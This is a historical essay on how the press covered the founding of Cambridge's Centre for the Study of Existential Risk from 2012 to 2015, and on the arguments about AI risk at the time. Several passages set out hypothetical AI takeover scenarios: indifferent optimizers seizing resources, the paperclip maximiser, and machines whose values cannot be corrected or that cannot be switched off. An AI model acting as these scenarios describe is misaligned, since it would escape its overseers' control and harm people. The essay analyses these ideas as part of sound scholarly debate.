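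The count has serious limits. The list covers only 16 of the 119 sources Google News was showing for the story, or about 13 per cent. Betterthanwell called it "a small selection" and did not explain how he or she had chosen the stories. Betterthanwell was struck by the number of Terminator pictures, and so might easily have picked more of the stories that had them. Even in a random sample, 11 out of 16 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 40 to 90 per cent.

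The stories weren't independent of one another either. Fox's came from the Sun, and the two Indian papers on the list appear to have shared a headline. One link leads to a round-up whose web address mentions a grenade-catching robot from Disney and a machine that flips burgers, so Cambridge was probably only part of its subject. A content analysis codes a defined sample of news items by fixed categories. It would have needed a rule for cases like these and preferably a second reader to check the first, but Manfred read the stories once and posted the totals.

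The count also doesn't measure tone. Another commenter pointed out that the Guardian mentioned the Terminator only in the header above an article by Rees that contained no science fiction, yet the piece would count the same as a story entirely about killer robots. The figures are good evidence that references to the film were widespread in this group of stories, but they can't show how many of the 119 sources mentioned it or how many made fun of the centre.

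### The argument over the Sunday Times feature

Bryan Appleyard wrote a long feature on the subject for the Sunday Times. Forum members were already discussing it under betterthanwell's post, so it probably ran on 25 November, the Sunday of the release. In an interview with the American radio producer WNYC Studios, Rees said that "a big article in a British newspaper" had publicised the centre, and he may have meant Appleyard's.

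People who worked on AI risk were unhappy with it. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, commented that it contained "some serious errors". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of FHI called the article "a bit unfortunate" and said that his colleagues were not too impressed. He also warned that it was easy to miss that the more controversial statements were Appleyard's own thoughts, as he had on a first, quick reading.

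The main quarrel was over Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, whom Appleyard had interviewed. In the passage betterthanwell quoted, Appleyard found Yudkowsky's understanding of moral norms simplistic. Yudkowsky had said, "You would not kill a baby", which Appleyard took as an example of a norm that programmers could easily give a machine. Appleyard objected that some people do kill babies, and that SS officers had done so routinely once Nazism had changed their society. He thought machines would be much further removed from human norms, however people programmed them.

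Betterthanwell thought it difficult to make this mistake in good faith. The same comment includes a first-person update from someone who had told Appleyard of the mistake and said he "simply denied" that the article was wrong on the point. It isn't clear whether betterthanwell wrote the update or was quoting another critic, and there is no account of the exchange from Appleyard.

The critics have the better case on the substance. If Yudkowsky had thought such norms easy to program, his institute would have had little reason to work on safety. Appleyard's objection, that machines would be far removed from human norms, is close to what Yudkowsky had been arguing for years. But the charge of dishonesty is much weaker. Nobody produced a recording or transcript of the interview. Yudkowsky may have offered the baby as an example of something people take for granted and machines would not, and an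 interviewer new to the argument could have honestly misunderstood its purpose.

### Mockery and bait

Some writers simply made fun of the centre. Grist, an American environmental site, called Cambridge "fancypants", suggested that the British drink so much that they are probably hallucinating half the time, and took comfort that the robots would kill Price first. Maclean's, a Canadian magazine, headlined its piece *Three technophobes join forces to battle the rise of the machines*, although one of the three had co-founded Skype. It called Rees a "technology alarmist" and in the same sentence misspelled his name as "Reese", the surname of the hero of "The Terminator". V3, a technology site, offered the centre its own list of threats to humanity, including robot butlers that enslave their owners.

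More of the stories used the film to attract readers and then reported the founders fairly. One test of fairness is whether a reader would learn that Price was worried about indifferent machines rather than hostile ones like those in the film. The Sun passes easily. After mentioning Schwarzenegger and Skynet, it quoted Price on "intelligences that are simply indifferent to us" and reported Rees's complaint that people fret about train crashes and carcinogens in food while ignoring rare catastrophes. Neither remark is in the press release, so someone at the paper had looked beyond it. Millman's *Cambridge University boffins to combat rise of the machines* put "boffins" and a "Terminator-style threat" above a plain report that included Price's gorilla example. The BBC's story also passes, despite its headline and picture.

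Metro's *Hasta la vista, humanity... Will robots wipe out mankind like Terminators?* (2012) is harder to classify. The free newspaper joked about readers "unfortunate enough" to have sat through all four Terminator films, and printed a graphic of film robots that might destroy mankind. It also described the founders' aims correctly and reported Price's point about indifference in one sentence. It then cited Massimo Barbato, whom it introduced as an AI expert, on what kind of attack to expect. Barbato predicted that a robot uprising would probably begin as a computer virus like Stuxnet, a worm that sabotaged industrial machinery. He also said that every science-fiction scenario was possible, including robots wiping out humans. The article's wildest claims therefore came from an outside expert who welcomed the centre, but readers could easily have taken them for the founders' views.

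A mocking piece could be more informative than a serious one. Grist, between jokes, quoted Price's line about machines that are "not malicious". The Millennium Post ran a short agency story without jokes that mentioned the film, the four threats and Good's paper, but included nothing from Price or Tallinn about why a machine might be dangerous. Its readers learned that experts feared robots but would have had to guess why, probably from the film.

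Broadcasters used the Terminator films too. According to a LessWrong commenter, NPR's "Morning Edition" gave the centre about 30 seconds, including a clip of Schwarzenegger saying "Hasta la vista, baby". WNYC opened its interview with a clip from the first film, after which Rees named nuclear war, bioterror, pandemics, cyberterrorism and climate change before mentioning computers with minds of their own. When Marketplace (2012) covered the story on American public radio on 26 December, the presenter introduced it with a joke about dogs and said the centre's name would have made Albert Camus proud.

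Many of the jokes depended on Cambridge's age and prestige. Metro began by saying that readers might not expect a paper on robots taking over the world from one of Britain's top universities. Maclean's noted that the university had survived both the bubonic plague and the Blitz. The same story about an obscure institute would have lacked the contrast between an ancient university and a killer robot, and newspapers might not have run it.

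A few writers also treated Cambridge's name as a reason to take the subject seriously. The Next Web, in *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012), put "believe it or not" in its first sentence, but then noted the project's respectable advisers, "not to mention the Cambridge name". Complex joked that readers could now "officially" start worrying about insidious robots, on the authority of the world's fourth-oldest university.

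## How the founders and their critics argued over the coverage, 2012 to 2013

In the week of the launch, the Guardian ran an article about the centre by Martin Rees under a "Terminator studies" headline. Rees had written mostly about dangers other than AI, which he put last and called a sci-fi scenario. A commenter on betterthanwell's LessWrong post noticed the emphasis and wondered whether the founders disagreed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of FHI confirmed that their priorities differed.

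The headline therefore went to the founder who had the least use for it. Rees's choice of words also didn't help his colleagues Price and Tallinn, who had urged people that August to "stop treating intelligent machines as the stuff of science fiction".

Rees went further on the WNYC Studios programme "On the Media". When the presenter, Brooke Gladstone, asked for his lowest-probability existential risk, he answered, "I hope the runaway computer catastrophe is no probability, but I don't know." He also said that the "generally positive response" to the publicity had amazed him, and that he hoped the centre would now find enough money to employ people. Nobody had measured the tone of the coverage, and some of it was plain mockery. Rees was probably right that most reporters had described the centre's aims without hostility, but he offered no evidence beyond his own impression.

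Gladstone then suggested that the media loved stories of imminent destruction, regardless of how likely it was. Rees agreed, saying that pictures of film robots had given this story everything the media wanted, and that the "most journalistically appealing risks" might be the least probable ones. He took this as a reason to have a centre, since academics could work out which dangers deserved attention before "flaky scare mongers" took over the subject. This is a reasonable case for research, but it reflects awkwardly on the launch, because the University of Cambridge had given most of its press release to the danger whose probability Rees hoped was zero.

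### Sandberg's silliness heuristic

Anders Sandberg, also of FHI, was less pleased with the coverage and tried to explain it. On the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, he argued that people judge most messages by their surface features and drop the ones that look silly before weighing any evidence. He called this the silliness heuristic, and distinguished four kinds of silliness:

- **Epistemic:** the claim looks obviously false, offends common sense, seems wildly improbable or lacks credible experts.
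- **Practical:** it would make no difference to the listener whether the claim was true.
- **Social:** taking the claim seriously would make the listener look foolish, or link them to people of low status.
- **Political:** the claim has few supporters, conflicts with values that people hold sacred, or might harm the community if people discussed it.

Sandberg accepted that dismissing ideas because they sound silly filters out a lot of nonsense, but he thought the habit unreliable for new technology because people's sense of the absurd comes from past experience. Claims also look silly by association, as when a sober one appears beside a picture of a red-eyed robot. Price had made a similar point about scientists who avoid a subject to protect their reputations, but Sandberg's account also covers readers with no scientific reputation to lose. Critics were still dismissing claims by association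 a decade later, when Price (2023) responded to a Washington Post article that quoted critics of AI risk as saying that such claims "sound closer to a religion than research".

He described the spread of the robot pictures as a loop. Editors want a striking contrast, and "staid old Cambridge" studying wild threats provides one. They illustrate the story with the image everybody associates with machines gone wrong, the Terminator, even if the researchers have explained that they mean something else. Other outlets copy the story and distort it a little more. Readers, including other journalists, form their idea of the subject from the pictures, and that idea shapes the next story.

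The November stories support most of this. Several writers played on the university's age, and Price's remark about machines that were "not malicious" changed as outlets took it from one another. The last step is a guess, because nobody asked readers what they had concluded. Wendy Grossman, a technology writer, offered a different explanation in the net.wars column *Robot wars* (30 November 2012). She suggested that people, like other animals, instinctively assume that things that move by themselves are more intelligent than things that don't. A robot vacuum cleaner therefore seems cleverer than a modern dishwasher, though she thought the dishwasher was smarter. If she was right, editors would have chosen robots over software even without copying one another.

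Sandberg considered four ways for researchers to avoid ridicule, and each had a drawback. They could be boring and speak of "reducing the risk of intelligence excursions", but then the public and grant-makers would ignore them too. They could talk only to important people, but he thought such people were often more afraid than others of looking foolish. They could play down everything radical, but then they would lose what made the research worth doing, and would soon be trying to silence colleagues who mentioned radical ideas. He preferred the fourth way, which was to build up slowly, leading people from one sensible proposition to the next. He admitted that this doesn't fit into a sound bite and might take a lifetime.

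One LessWrong commenter was less worried about the films. The commenter's conversations about existential risk tended to start with the Terminator and move through drones and Skynet to specialised AI, general AI and finally "friendly" AI, with each listener stopping wherever they felt comfortable. On that view, a silly picture might help introduce people to the subject. Sandberg's account implies that most listeners would stop at the first step, but neither he nor the commenter had figures to support their view.

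Sandberg's harder problem was deciding which silly ideas deserve attention. If astronomers disagreed about whether a nearby asteroid would hit the Earth, most people would pay for a proper investigation. If somebody proposed to study the risk from summoning demons, most people would refuse to fund it, and he thought they would be right. He grouped AI with the asteroid because experts disagree about it, but he also said there was reason to doubt those experts. He concluded that the effort spent checking a claim should depend on how likely it seems, how much it would matter if true, and how much later work the check would save. When a claim concerns human extinction, its importance can outweigh its improbability, which makes it hard to reject even the study of demons under this rule.

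A comment under the post suggested that an extinction risk below 1 in 7 billion per year might be too small to bother with, because with seven billion people alive it means less than one expected death a year. The comment added that anyone who counts future generations would have to set the limit far lower, and that people are seldom sure enough of their reasoning to establish such a small number. If each argument against a danger has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, three independent arguments reduce the chance that all of them are wrong to one in a billion. Getting below the limit would take a fourth, and arguments about the same subject are rarely independent.

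### Price's essay in the New York Times

On 27 January 2013 the New York Times published the essay in which Price told the story of the Copenhagen taxi. The rest of the essay was the fullest argument any of the founders had yet made to newspaper readers. Price claimed no great expertise and remained less pessimistic than Tallinn had been in the taxi. He mentioned a Cambridge zoologist who was most afraid of designer bacteria and found the risk from AI comparatively far-fetched. Price concluded that intelligence would probably escape the limits of biology at some point, and he saw "no compelling grounds for confidence" that people would come through it in reasonable shape.

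He argued for this in three steps:

1. Human intelligence is contingent. Evolution produced it under tight limits. The brain had to fit through a birth canal, run on something like 1,000 calories a day and develop by mutation and selection from whatever existed before. Nothing suggests that these limits lead to the best possible intelligence.
2. This intelligence explains human success. It lets people control their surroundings better than other species can, and it has hardly changed for thousands of years. Price compared it to Mount Fuji, a peak on which people have always lived and from which they dominate the landscape.
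3. Technology may get round the biological limits, either by altering human minds or by building machines that do what brains do, only faster and better. The mountain would then change shape, or higher ones would rise beside it.

If all three are true, what has kept people dominant is no longer fixed. Price asked who "we" would be afterwards: ordinary humans living among superior machines, humans with extended minds, or something "entirely posthuman". He said these options were neither complete nor well formulated, and he didn't claim that machines would replace humanity.

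The first two steps are the strongest part of the essay. A reader can accept both without any opinion about computers, and together they show why a change in the third would matter so much. Price knew people would contest the third step, and he answered three objections to it.

The first objection was that nobody can say what intelligence is. Price told readers to ask what it does, and answered that it controls the environment. People can then ask whether machines might do this better than they do, without defining intelligence. Commenters on LessWrong, in a thread called *NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI*, liked this argument. One of them recalled that the philosopher David Chalmers had shown how to state the case for an intelligence explosion without using the word "intelligence". The case needs only a capacity that can amplify itself, and the claims that people can build systems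 with more of it than they have and that more of it brings changes in something people care about.

Price was less careful with "control", the word he used instead. To anyone who thought machines could not control things, he replied that they already drive cars. But a self-driving car controls its own movement along a road that people built. Humanity controls the planet in a much broader sense, by farming, building and making tools for purposes it chooses. The car is poor evidence that machines could do the same, as his argument requires.

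Others objected that minds are fundamentally different from computers. Price was willing to suppose that they are, and that no computer will ever write philosophy or appreciate the sublime, but he asked why that should stop a computer from controlling the Earth more effectively than people do. He described what people worried about AI called "dumb optimizers", machines with a simple goal, such as making IKEA furniture, which work out that they could make far more of it by seizing resources that people need. This answers the objection well, because a machine could be dangerous without being able to do philosophy. The word "dumb" is misleading, though, because only the goal is simple. To take and hold the world's resources against human opposition, the machine would have to plan, predict what people would do and cope with situations its makers never considered. The example makes such a machine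 easier to imagine, but it isn't evidence that one is likely to exist.

Price had two replies to people who pointed to AI's poor record, and both were also meant to answer the previous objection. The first, "the blow to the head", was the founders' earlier argument that the brain shows machine intelligence to be possible in principle. He conceded that biology might already have reached some maximum, or that the puzzle might be too hard for people to solve in the foreseeable future, but asked whether readers would bet their grandchildren on either. The second, "the blow from below", asked doubters how much of what biology does they thought machines could match, such as what a fish or an early mammal does. Wherever they drew the line, they would have to name the next thing biology does that no machine could.

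The second reply is good, and it puts the burden of proof on people who believe in a barrier. But critics who complain about AI's record may not believe in any barrier and may only think that progress is slow. Price answered them by saying that progress might not be slow.

### What the essay left open

Price ended by saying that he saw "no good reason to believe" that intelligence would never exist outside the brain, or would not do so on "time scales we could reasonably care about". The first part follows from his argument, but he gave no evidence about the rate of progress, so he had shown neither that the wait would be long nor that it would be short.

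The case for danger has a similar gap. Price showed that people could lose their dominance, but whether that would hurt them depends on the machines' goals, which he discussed little in the essay beyond the furniture factory. He said more in the Cambridge alumni magazine, where he warned that an AI would probably not share human values, because these are "the product of millions of years of evolution in social settings".

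Richard Baron took up that remark in *Artificial intelligence and values* (2013), posted on a philosophy blog in March. He imagined a machine that always acts to reduce disorder on Earth, dumping the extra disorder in outer space. It could make every decision it faced and still have nothing that people would recognise as values. Baron then asked how the makers of a machine with the wrong values might correct it. If they overrode its bad decisions one at a time, the source of those decisions would remain, and the machine would go wrong again in cases they had not foreseen, so they would have to change something deeper. But if the software had developed by itself, as a neural network does, they might find no separate part that held its values. They could switch the machine off, unless they had come to rely on it for food and clean water.

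This comes closer than anything in the newspaper essay to explaining why a mistake might be hard to undo. But it depends on a prediction that people will hand over vital services before they understand the machine.

Price closed with an argument he took from Tallinn, that a seat belt is worth wearing even if an accident is unlikely and even though belts occasionally make things worse. Rees had made a similar comparison to household insurance on WNYC. But people know roughly how often those accidents happen and how much the precautions help. Nobody knew either of these things for AI, so the comparisons support paying for research more than they support any particular safety measure.

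On LessWrong, one commenter called Price's essay "miles ahead of basically every other similar piece" because Price understood that an AI could be dangerous without being malicious, and was pleased that he had left out films and Asimov's laws of robotics. Others complained that New York Times readers had missed the point, and one urged forum members to correct them. The complaints came from people who already agreed with Price, but they suggest that a careful essay with no robots in it could get much the same reaction as a careless story with a Terminator at the top.

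### Michael Brooks and the natural catastrophes

In *Waiting for the end of the world*, a joking December column for the New Statesman, Brooks (2012) called Rees a "noted doom-monger" and objected, among other things, that natural disasters were much scarier than man-made ones. He wrote that a catastrophic supervolcano was likely in the next 100,000 years, that an asteroid with global effects struck about twice every million years, and that radiation from an exploding star might destroy the ozone layer every few hundred million years.

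Brooks's own figures weaken his point, since over a century they come to roughly a 1-in-1,000 chance for the volcano, 1 in 5,000 for the asteroid and less than one in a million for the star. The founders had answers too, though they didn't name Brooks. Rees told WNYC Studios that asteroids were no more of a threat now than they had been to the Neanderthals. In January Price wrote that the centre would concentrate on technology because natural risks were "comparatively well studied and, arguably, comparatively minor". Neither could give a probability for extinction by technology, so "comparatively minor" was a judgement, though a sensible one.

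Brooks also argued that most of humanity had survived every viral pandemic, so there was no reason to think an engineered virus would cause extinction. This argument is weaker than it seems, because past pandemics came from viruses that had evolved, and an engineer can combine traits that evolution has not. However, Rees's bet was about a million deaths, which is far short of extinction, so Brooks could have accepted it without changing his argument.

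On AI, he said that engineers had been trying to make self-aware machines for decades "without success", and that such machines might not want to destroy people, "at least, not until they get to know us". Price's replies about AI's record partly answer the first remark. The second remark misses the founders' argument, which doesn't depend on machines being self-aware or wanting to destroy anyone.

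Brooks's best objection received no reply. He thought that projects like Cambridge's focused on events that would mainly hurt rich countries, such as a nuclear strike on a capital or the loss of the electricity grid, while poorer places faced "total wipeout" from climate change they had not caused. He proposed a Tuvalu Project for Existential Risk, whose islanders might conclude that a small nuclear war between the major civilisations would solve their most pressing problem. The founders could have replied that extinction would kill everyone and that their list included "extreme climate change", but they meant climate change that threatened the species. In Nick Bostrom's terms, the loss of Tuvalu would be terminal but local, and a centre that followed his definition would have to rank it below a disaster that nobody was sure could happen. Brooks returned to the subject in *Nuclear armaments?*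 (2015), joking about robot politicians after FHI and another foundation put AI on a list of twelve threats.

### Whether the fear was really about machines

*The Terminator Time Travels to Cambridge University to Study Nietzsche*, an open letter to the centre published in The Hooded Utilitarian, made a different complaint. It quotes Price's New York Times essay, so it dates from the end of January 2013 or later. The writer, an English professor at a small liberal arts college, had asked a book club to read the material on the centre's website and thought the material belonged to the nineteenth century. Mary Shelley's Frankenstein had feared "a race of devils", H. G. Wells had warned in 1891 of a "Coming Beast" that would sweep humanity away, and Bernard Shaw's Superman of 1903 would have no use for human morality.

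The professor's serious charge was that the centre wrote about technology as a rival species. In the letter, the professor argued that asking whether machines will be "our descendants or our conquerors", or worrying about humans merging with them, repeats language that people once used about race, mixed marriage and eugenics. The professor warned that a prediction so similar to the fears of the past is probably wrong, but did not deny that the technologies could be as harmful as the centre feared.

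Some of the professor's criticism treats the works on a reading list as if one person had written them. For example, the line about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology making humans "an endangered species" comes from Bill Joy's 2000 essay in Wired. Price had used the word "posthuman" in a list of possibilities, without suggesting contaminated blood. He also expected machines to be unlike people because they had not evolved as people did, which contradicts the charge in one respect. The criticism is better supported by Price's comparison between humans and gorillas, which does present machines as a competing species and so makes it easy to imagine them wanting territory. There is no sign that the centre replied.

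Kathleen Richardson, an anthropologist of robots who had taken her PhD at Cambridge, made a related point in *Will robots take over the world?* (2013), a question-and-answer piece that the university released in July. She said that the fear of robots had "much more to say about human fear of each other" than about anything technical in the machines. In her view, people see robots as an independent threat in the same way that they see faces in clouds, and then imagine the machines to be more powerful than they are. Her argument may well explain why the Terminator appealed to picture editors, but it can't settle whether the danger is real, since people can fear a real danger for bad reasons.

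Rees and Richardson answered the same questions separately, without responding to each other. Rees said the people who should worry were futurologists who believed in the "singularity", when robots take over and design still better robots. He expected machines with superhuman intellect "within a few centuries" and wanted robots kept as "idiot savants" that could calculate but not outwit anyone.

### What AI researchers said

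Few AI researchers took part in the argument. On 28 November 2012 the Russian state broadcaster Voice of Russia held a half-hour discussion between Bostrom, Grossman and two professors, Mark Bishop (cognitive computing, Goldsmiths, London) and Noel Sharkey (AI and robotics, Sheffield). It posted the discussion the next day as *Artificial intelligence* (2012). Grossman wrote in her net.wars column that the conversation ranged from consciousness to automated share trading, and that "pretty much everyone agreed" there was too little evidence to predict when machines might be intelligent enough to threaten humanity. Price had also said he couldn't predict this, so their agreement didn't rebut him, but it left the urgency of the matter unsupported.

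Grossman was glad that the founders were thinking about such things, but she considered synthetic biology a much more immediate danger and thought the real killer machines were weapons. Human Rights Watch had just called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and she pointed out that partly automated ones were already a problem, because an operator with seconds to decide will usually accept the machine's recommendation. The founders did not reply to this. Sharkey still held his view of the larger question years later, when he told the Science Media Centre that AI posed many dangers but "there is no existential threat or any evidence for one".

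Eyal Dechter answered Price's newspaper essay within days in *Is AI scary?* (2013). He had spent many months trying to build an AI algorithm with an evolutionary element, and was "not remotely worried". He thought this experience made his doubts about rapid progress better informed than most, but he chose not to explain them and instead singled out Price's passage about the brain. His experience is fair evidence of how hard the work was in 2013. Price had already accepted that it might be too hard for the foreseeable future, so the two disagreed mainly about whether that possibility was a reason to relax.

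Daniel Wolpert, a Cambridge engineer who studies how the brain controls movement, came closest to separating the two questions. In the July piece he said that no machine could recognise objects or speech as reliably and flexibly as a person (machines have since become very good at both), and that expecting anything near human creative intelligence within 50 years would be "highly ambitious". He still thought it reasonable to be concerned about a time when robots could design better robots. His department put the piece on its own website as University of Cambridge's *We ask the experts*, highlighting his concern at the top and leaving his doubts about timing in the text. The university itself had chosen the headline about robots taking over the world.

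## From announcement to working centre, 2013 to 2015

CSER nearly began with a large European grant. Soon after the launch, Price approached Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and in January 2013 the two groups applied to the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of academic research, for a five-year project called "A New Science of Existential Risk". Price, Rees and Bostrom planned to lead it with Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist who studies sustainability and what people owe to future generations. The bid passed the first two rounds, and Ó hÉigeartaigh expected that CSER could be hiring a full research team by spring 2014 if it won.

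The ERC turned the bid down at a late stage, around the end of 2013. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, the reviewers had ranked it very highly, but it had always been unlikely to succeed because the applicants wanted a lot of money for something that wasn't a traditional academic discipline. Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council rejected another application the group had submitted in the autumn, also after good reviews.

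In August 2015 the ERC gave Bostrom €2 million to study how people should prepare for speculative catastrophes, according to the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015), so it can't have objected to the subject itself. That project belonged largely to decision theory, an established field, and reviewers may have found it easier to judge than a proposal for a new science.

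### Tallinn's seed money and a manager on loan

By August 2013, Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) had agreed to host CSER and help with logistics. Ó hÉigeartaigh became acting manager for the next six to twelve months while keeping his job at FHI, and Tallinn funded part of his time so that FHI could pay someone to cover for him. In notes from late September, Open Philanthropy (2013), an American grant-making project, described CSER as still "in development", with a board of directors and one employee.

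The figures in *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014) show that CSER had little money. Tallinn had given £60,000, which paid for part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time, some administration, the website, workshops and travel. Another £24,000 allowed him to move to Cambridge and increase his time at CSER from 30 to 80 per cent of the week. CSER had also been promised £50,000 a year, probably for three years, but it needed another £20,000 a year to employ one postdoctoral researcher. Nick Beckstead worked for FHI, CSER's Oxford counterpart, and warned readers that this might have made the questions too easy, but there was little reason to exaggerate such small sums. FHI was spending about £700,000 a year, so the £84,000 that CSER had received would have covered about six weeks of FHI's spending.

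Seventeen months after the announcement, CSER's top priority was still to find enough money to start research. It was preparing a £1.5 million application to a major foundation, with a result due in November. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that £1.5 million to £2 million would pay for a full-time director, four postdoctoral researchers and half of an administrator's time for three years. About £5 million would pay for the programme of eight or nine researchers in a large recent bid, presumably the one to the ERC. He thought that hiring only one researcher would be a poor test of the project.

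His second priority was to recruit influential people. He wanted CSER to be "powerful" academically and politically, so that its research would affect policy. CSER was far better at recruiting such people than at raising money. By early 2014 it had 26 advisers but no researchers.

### Stephen Hawking's name in the headlines

Hawking had become an adviser by August 2013, and newspapers noticed within weeks, when Rees gave a speech at the British Science Festival in Newcastle on 12 September. Rees said that people in Cambridge planned to compile "a more complete register of these existential risks", according to the transcript CSER published. Several newspapers called the register a "doomsday list".

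The full headline of The Independent's *Stephen Hawking's on the team* continued "but why no Bruce Willis?", a reference to the actor who saves the Earth from an asteroid in the 1998 film "Armageddon". The article itself was sober, quoting Rees at length and David Spiegelhalter on how a country that no longer stockpiles food might be 48 hours from riots. It did not quote Hawking. It listed six doomsday scenarios, with cyber attacks first and "malign computers" fifth, just before runaway climate change. The entry on computers said that intelligent ones might turn "hostile", so even a serious report missed the founders' point that indifferent machines would be dangerous enough.

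The Independent described what existed of CSER more accurately than the 2012 stories had. It called the centre "a loose coalition of scholars", and Rees said it was "still embryonic". He hoped to announce major funding later that year, and probably had the ERC bid in mind.

The Daily Mail was less restrained. Mcdermott (2013), in *Killer robots and crippling cyber attacks*, called the advisers "an improbable group of superheroes", under a headline about how the world would end "according to super brains such as Stephen Hawking". In Italy, Blitz Quotidiano repeated the story and described the group as 27 Cambridge scientists, although several, including George Church of Harvard, worked elsewhere. A third version, *Britain's academics to produce 'doomsday list' of catastrophic events* (2013), listed cyber attacks and engineered viruses before computers with minds of their own.

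Newspapers put Hawking in their headlines, although Rees gave the speech and made the argument. The previous November, when Hawking had no public connection with the project, many newspapers of the same kinds had used the Terminator in their headlines instead.

### The first public lecture

The three founders gave CSER's first public lecture on 26 February 2014 in Lady Mitchell Hall, fifteen months after the announcement. The abstract, in *Existential Risk* (Price, Rees and Tallinn, 2014), was milder than the 2012 press release and didn't mention AI. It warned that the greatest threats to human survival might come from technology, but added that the benefits would be "enormous" if people could avoid the pitfalls.

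Ó hÉigeartaigh used a similar approach with civil servants and businesspeople. In comments on LessWrong, where he posted as sean o h, he said he presented the work as "responsible innovation" and compared it to an insurance policy. British policymakers took his concerns more seriously if he first made clear that he favoured progress. He was careful with talk of "astronomical stakes", which some listeners, perhaps more in Europe than in America, found grandiose.

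The lecture prompted Kate Whitehead of the South China Morning Post to write a feature the following month. She began with supercomputers and a man-made virus, said that both might sound like the plots of Hollywood films, and then dropped the comparison. The rest was a straightforward account of CSER's three main subjects, covering synthetic biology, AI and extreme environmental threats in turn. Rees gave the example of an environmental extremist who thinks there are too many people and has the means to make a virus. Price still found AI the most compelling subject, and said that experts' estimates of when machines might match people ranged from 15 years away to the end of the century.

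Price also told Whitehead that the advisers had "been prepared to lend us their name", and that the more distinguished people did so, the harder it would be to sideline the subject. Whitehead agreed that if Hawking said something was worth thinking about, people would listen. They probably would, but Hawking's expertise was in black holes and the early universe. People who took AI seriously because of him were relying on his general reputation for intelligence, which is weaker evidence than the opinion of someone who builds AI systems.

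### AI in the news, January 2014 to January 2015

While CSER looked for money, events elsewhere brought AI to the attention of a much wider public. In late January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company that was trying to build general-purpose AI, for a reported £400 million. CSER had no part in the sale, though Tallinn had been an early investor in DeepMind.

On 1 May the Independent published an article by four scientists: Hawking, the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. They began with "Transcendence", a new film in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist whose mind survives inside a computer, and warned that dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake ever". They wrote that the short-term effect of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term effect on whether anyone can control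 it at all. Their reasoning was close to that of the Cambridge founders, and they too cited Good.

The four scientists complained that hardly anyone did serious research on the problem outside a few small institutes, and CSER was the first they named. At the time CSER had no researchers, and Hawking and Tegmark were recommending a centre they advised. Russell's signature mattered more as evidence, because few leading AI researchers had taken part in the argument of 2012 and 2013. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that FHI deserved some of the credit for Russell's involvement. But the Independent's headline presented the article as Hawking's, and he got most of the public attention, although he knew the least about computers of the four.

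Bostrom's book "Superintelligence" came out in Britain in July. It explained how a machine might become far more capable than people and why its makers might be unable to correct its goals. Bostrom was an adviser to CSER but wrote the book at Oxford. In August Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he told an audience at MIT that building AI was like "summoning the demon". By then he too was an adviser to CSER, according to *Apocalypse soon* (McBain, 2014).

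Hawking, who worked at Cambridge and advised CSER, made his best-known remark about AI on 2 December 2014, in an interview about the new software he used to speak, which Intel had developed with the British company SwiftKey. He told the BBC's technology correspondent, Rory Cellan-Jones, that the primitive forms of AI people already had were very useful, but that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He gave a brief version of Good's argument and added that slow biological evolution would leave humans unable to compete. He did not say when this might happen or why the machine's goals would conflict with people's, and he left out the May article's hope that AI could help end war, disease and poverty. For balance, the BBC included the view of Rollo Carpenter, who had created the chatbot Cleverbot and expected people to stay in charge for a good while.

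CSER was more directly involved in the last of these events. According to CSER's *About us*, it helped to organise a conference in Puerto Rico at the start of January 2015, which led to an open letter on AI. The main organiser was the Future of Life Institute, a new American charity whose founders included Tegmark and Tallinn. The letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention robots or extinction. Its wording was mild enough that people who disagreed completely about the size of the danger could sign it. Many AI researchers did, and Musk gave the institute $10 million for such research the same month.

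### The A-Team and the New Statesman

On 30 August 2014, between Musk's two warnings, the Guardian's Weekend magazine profiled Rees, Price, Tallinn and Dasgupta. The headline called them a "scientific A-Team", after the 1980s American television series about soldiers who rescue people, and mentioned killer viruses, rogue AI and a "paperclip apocalypse". The reporter presented himself as a baffled outsider and admitted to Price that he had never heard of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory.

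Ó hÉigeartaigh had helped with the article, and his LessWrong comments describe in unusual detail how qualifications disappeared from it. The Guardian had asked him for some catastrophic scenarios. He wrote about a modified virus, a failed attempt to cool the climate and new ways of manufacturing weapons, and asked the paper to make clear that these were worst cases, each with perhaps a 1 per cent chance. The published scenarios were more sensational and had far fewer caveats. He had also mentioned the paperclip maximiser in conversation, as a toy example like Price's furniture-making machine. The magazine listed it among the dangers, where he thought it looked "very silly", "possibly deliberately so".

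He considered giving interviews only where CSER could write or check the final text. FHI already kept a list of "safe hands" journalists, which he said had improved its coverage. But a couple of friends who knew nothing about the field came away from the article with a better impression than he expected. A LessWrong reader thought it by far the most positive and least sensational piece by an outsider, and remembered two earlier articles as "about 30% Terminator references". Two friends and a sympathetic forum member are a tiny sample, but almost no other readers' reactions were recorded. Their reactions suggest that people can take in the substance of an article despite a silly headline, which is the opposite of what Anders Sandberg's account of the silliness heuristic would predict.

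Sophie McBain's report for the New Statesman appeared on 25 September, and The New Republic ran it in America as *Apocalypse Soon*. McBain visited both universities and opened her report in Oxford, with men at whiteboards discussing whether superintelligent computers could wipe everyone out. She also mentioned the paperclip machine, but introduced it as an example that Bostrom sometimes used and then described the problem it illustrated. Daniel Dewey, who had left Google to join FHI, explained that people would want to tell a machine to achieve a simple goal "and not do anything else" drastic, and that nobody knew how to write that instruction. Her report therefore showed why the researchers used an example that a reader of the Guardian could have taken literally.

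McBain joked about the researchers' manners rather than their ideas, and twice described having drinks with people who seemed to prefer being in a library. She also asked the founders how much difference they could make, since they were unlikely to persuade scientists to abandon a whole field. Price was confident only of "a small difference". Tallinn, who had given away $800,000 that year, said that after a good phone call he sometimes joked, "that's another billion saved".

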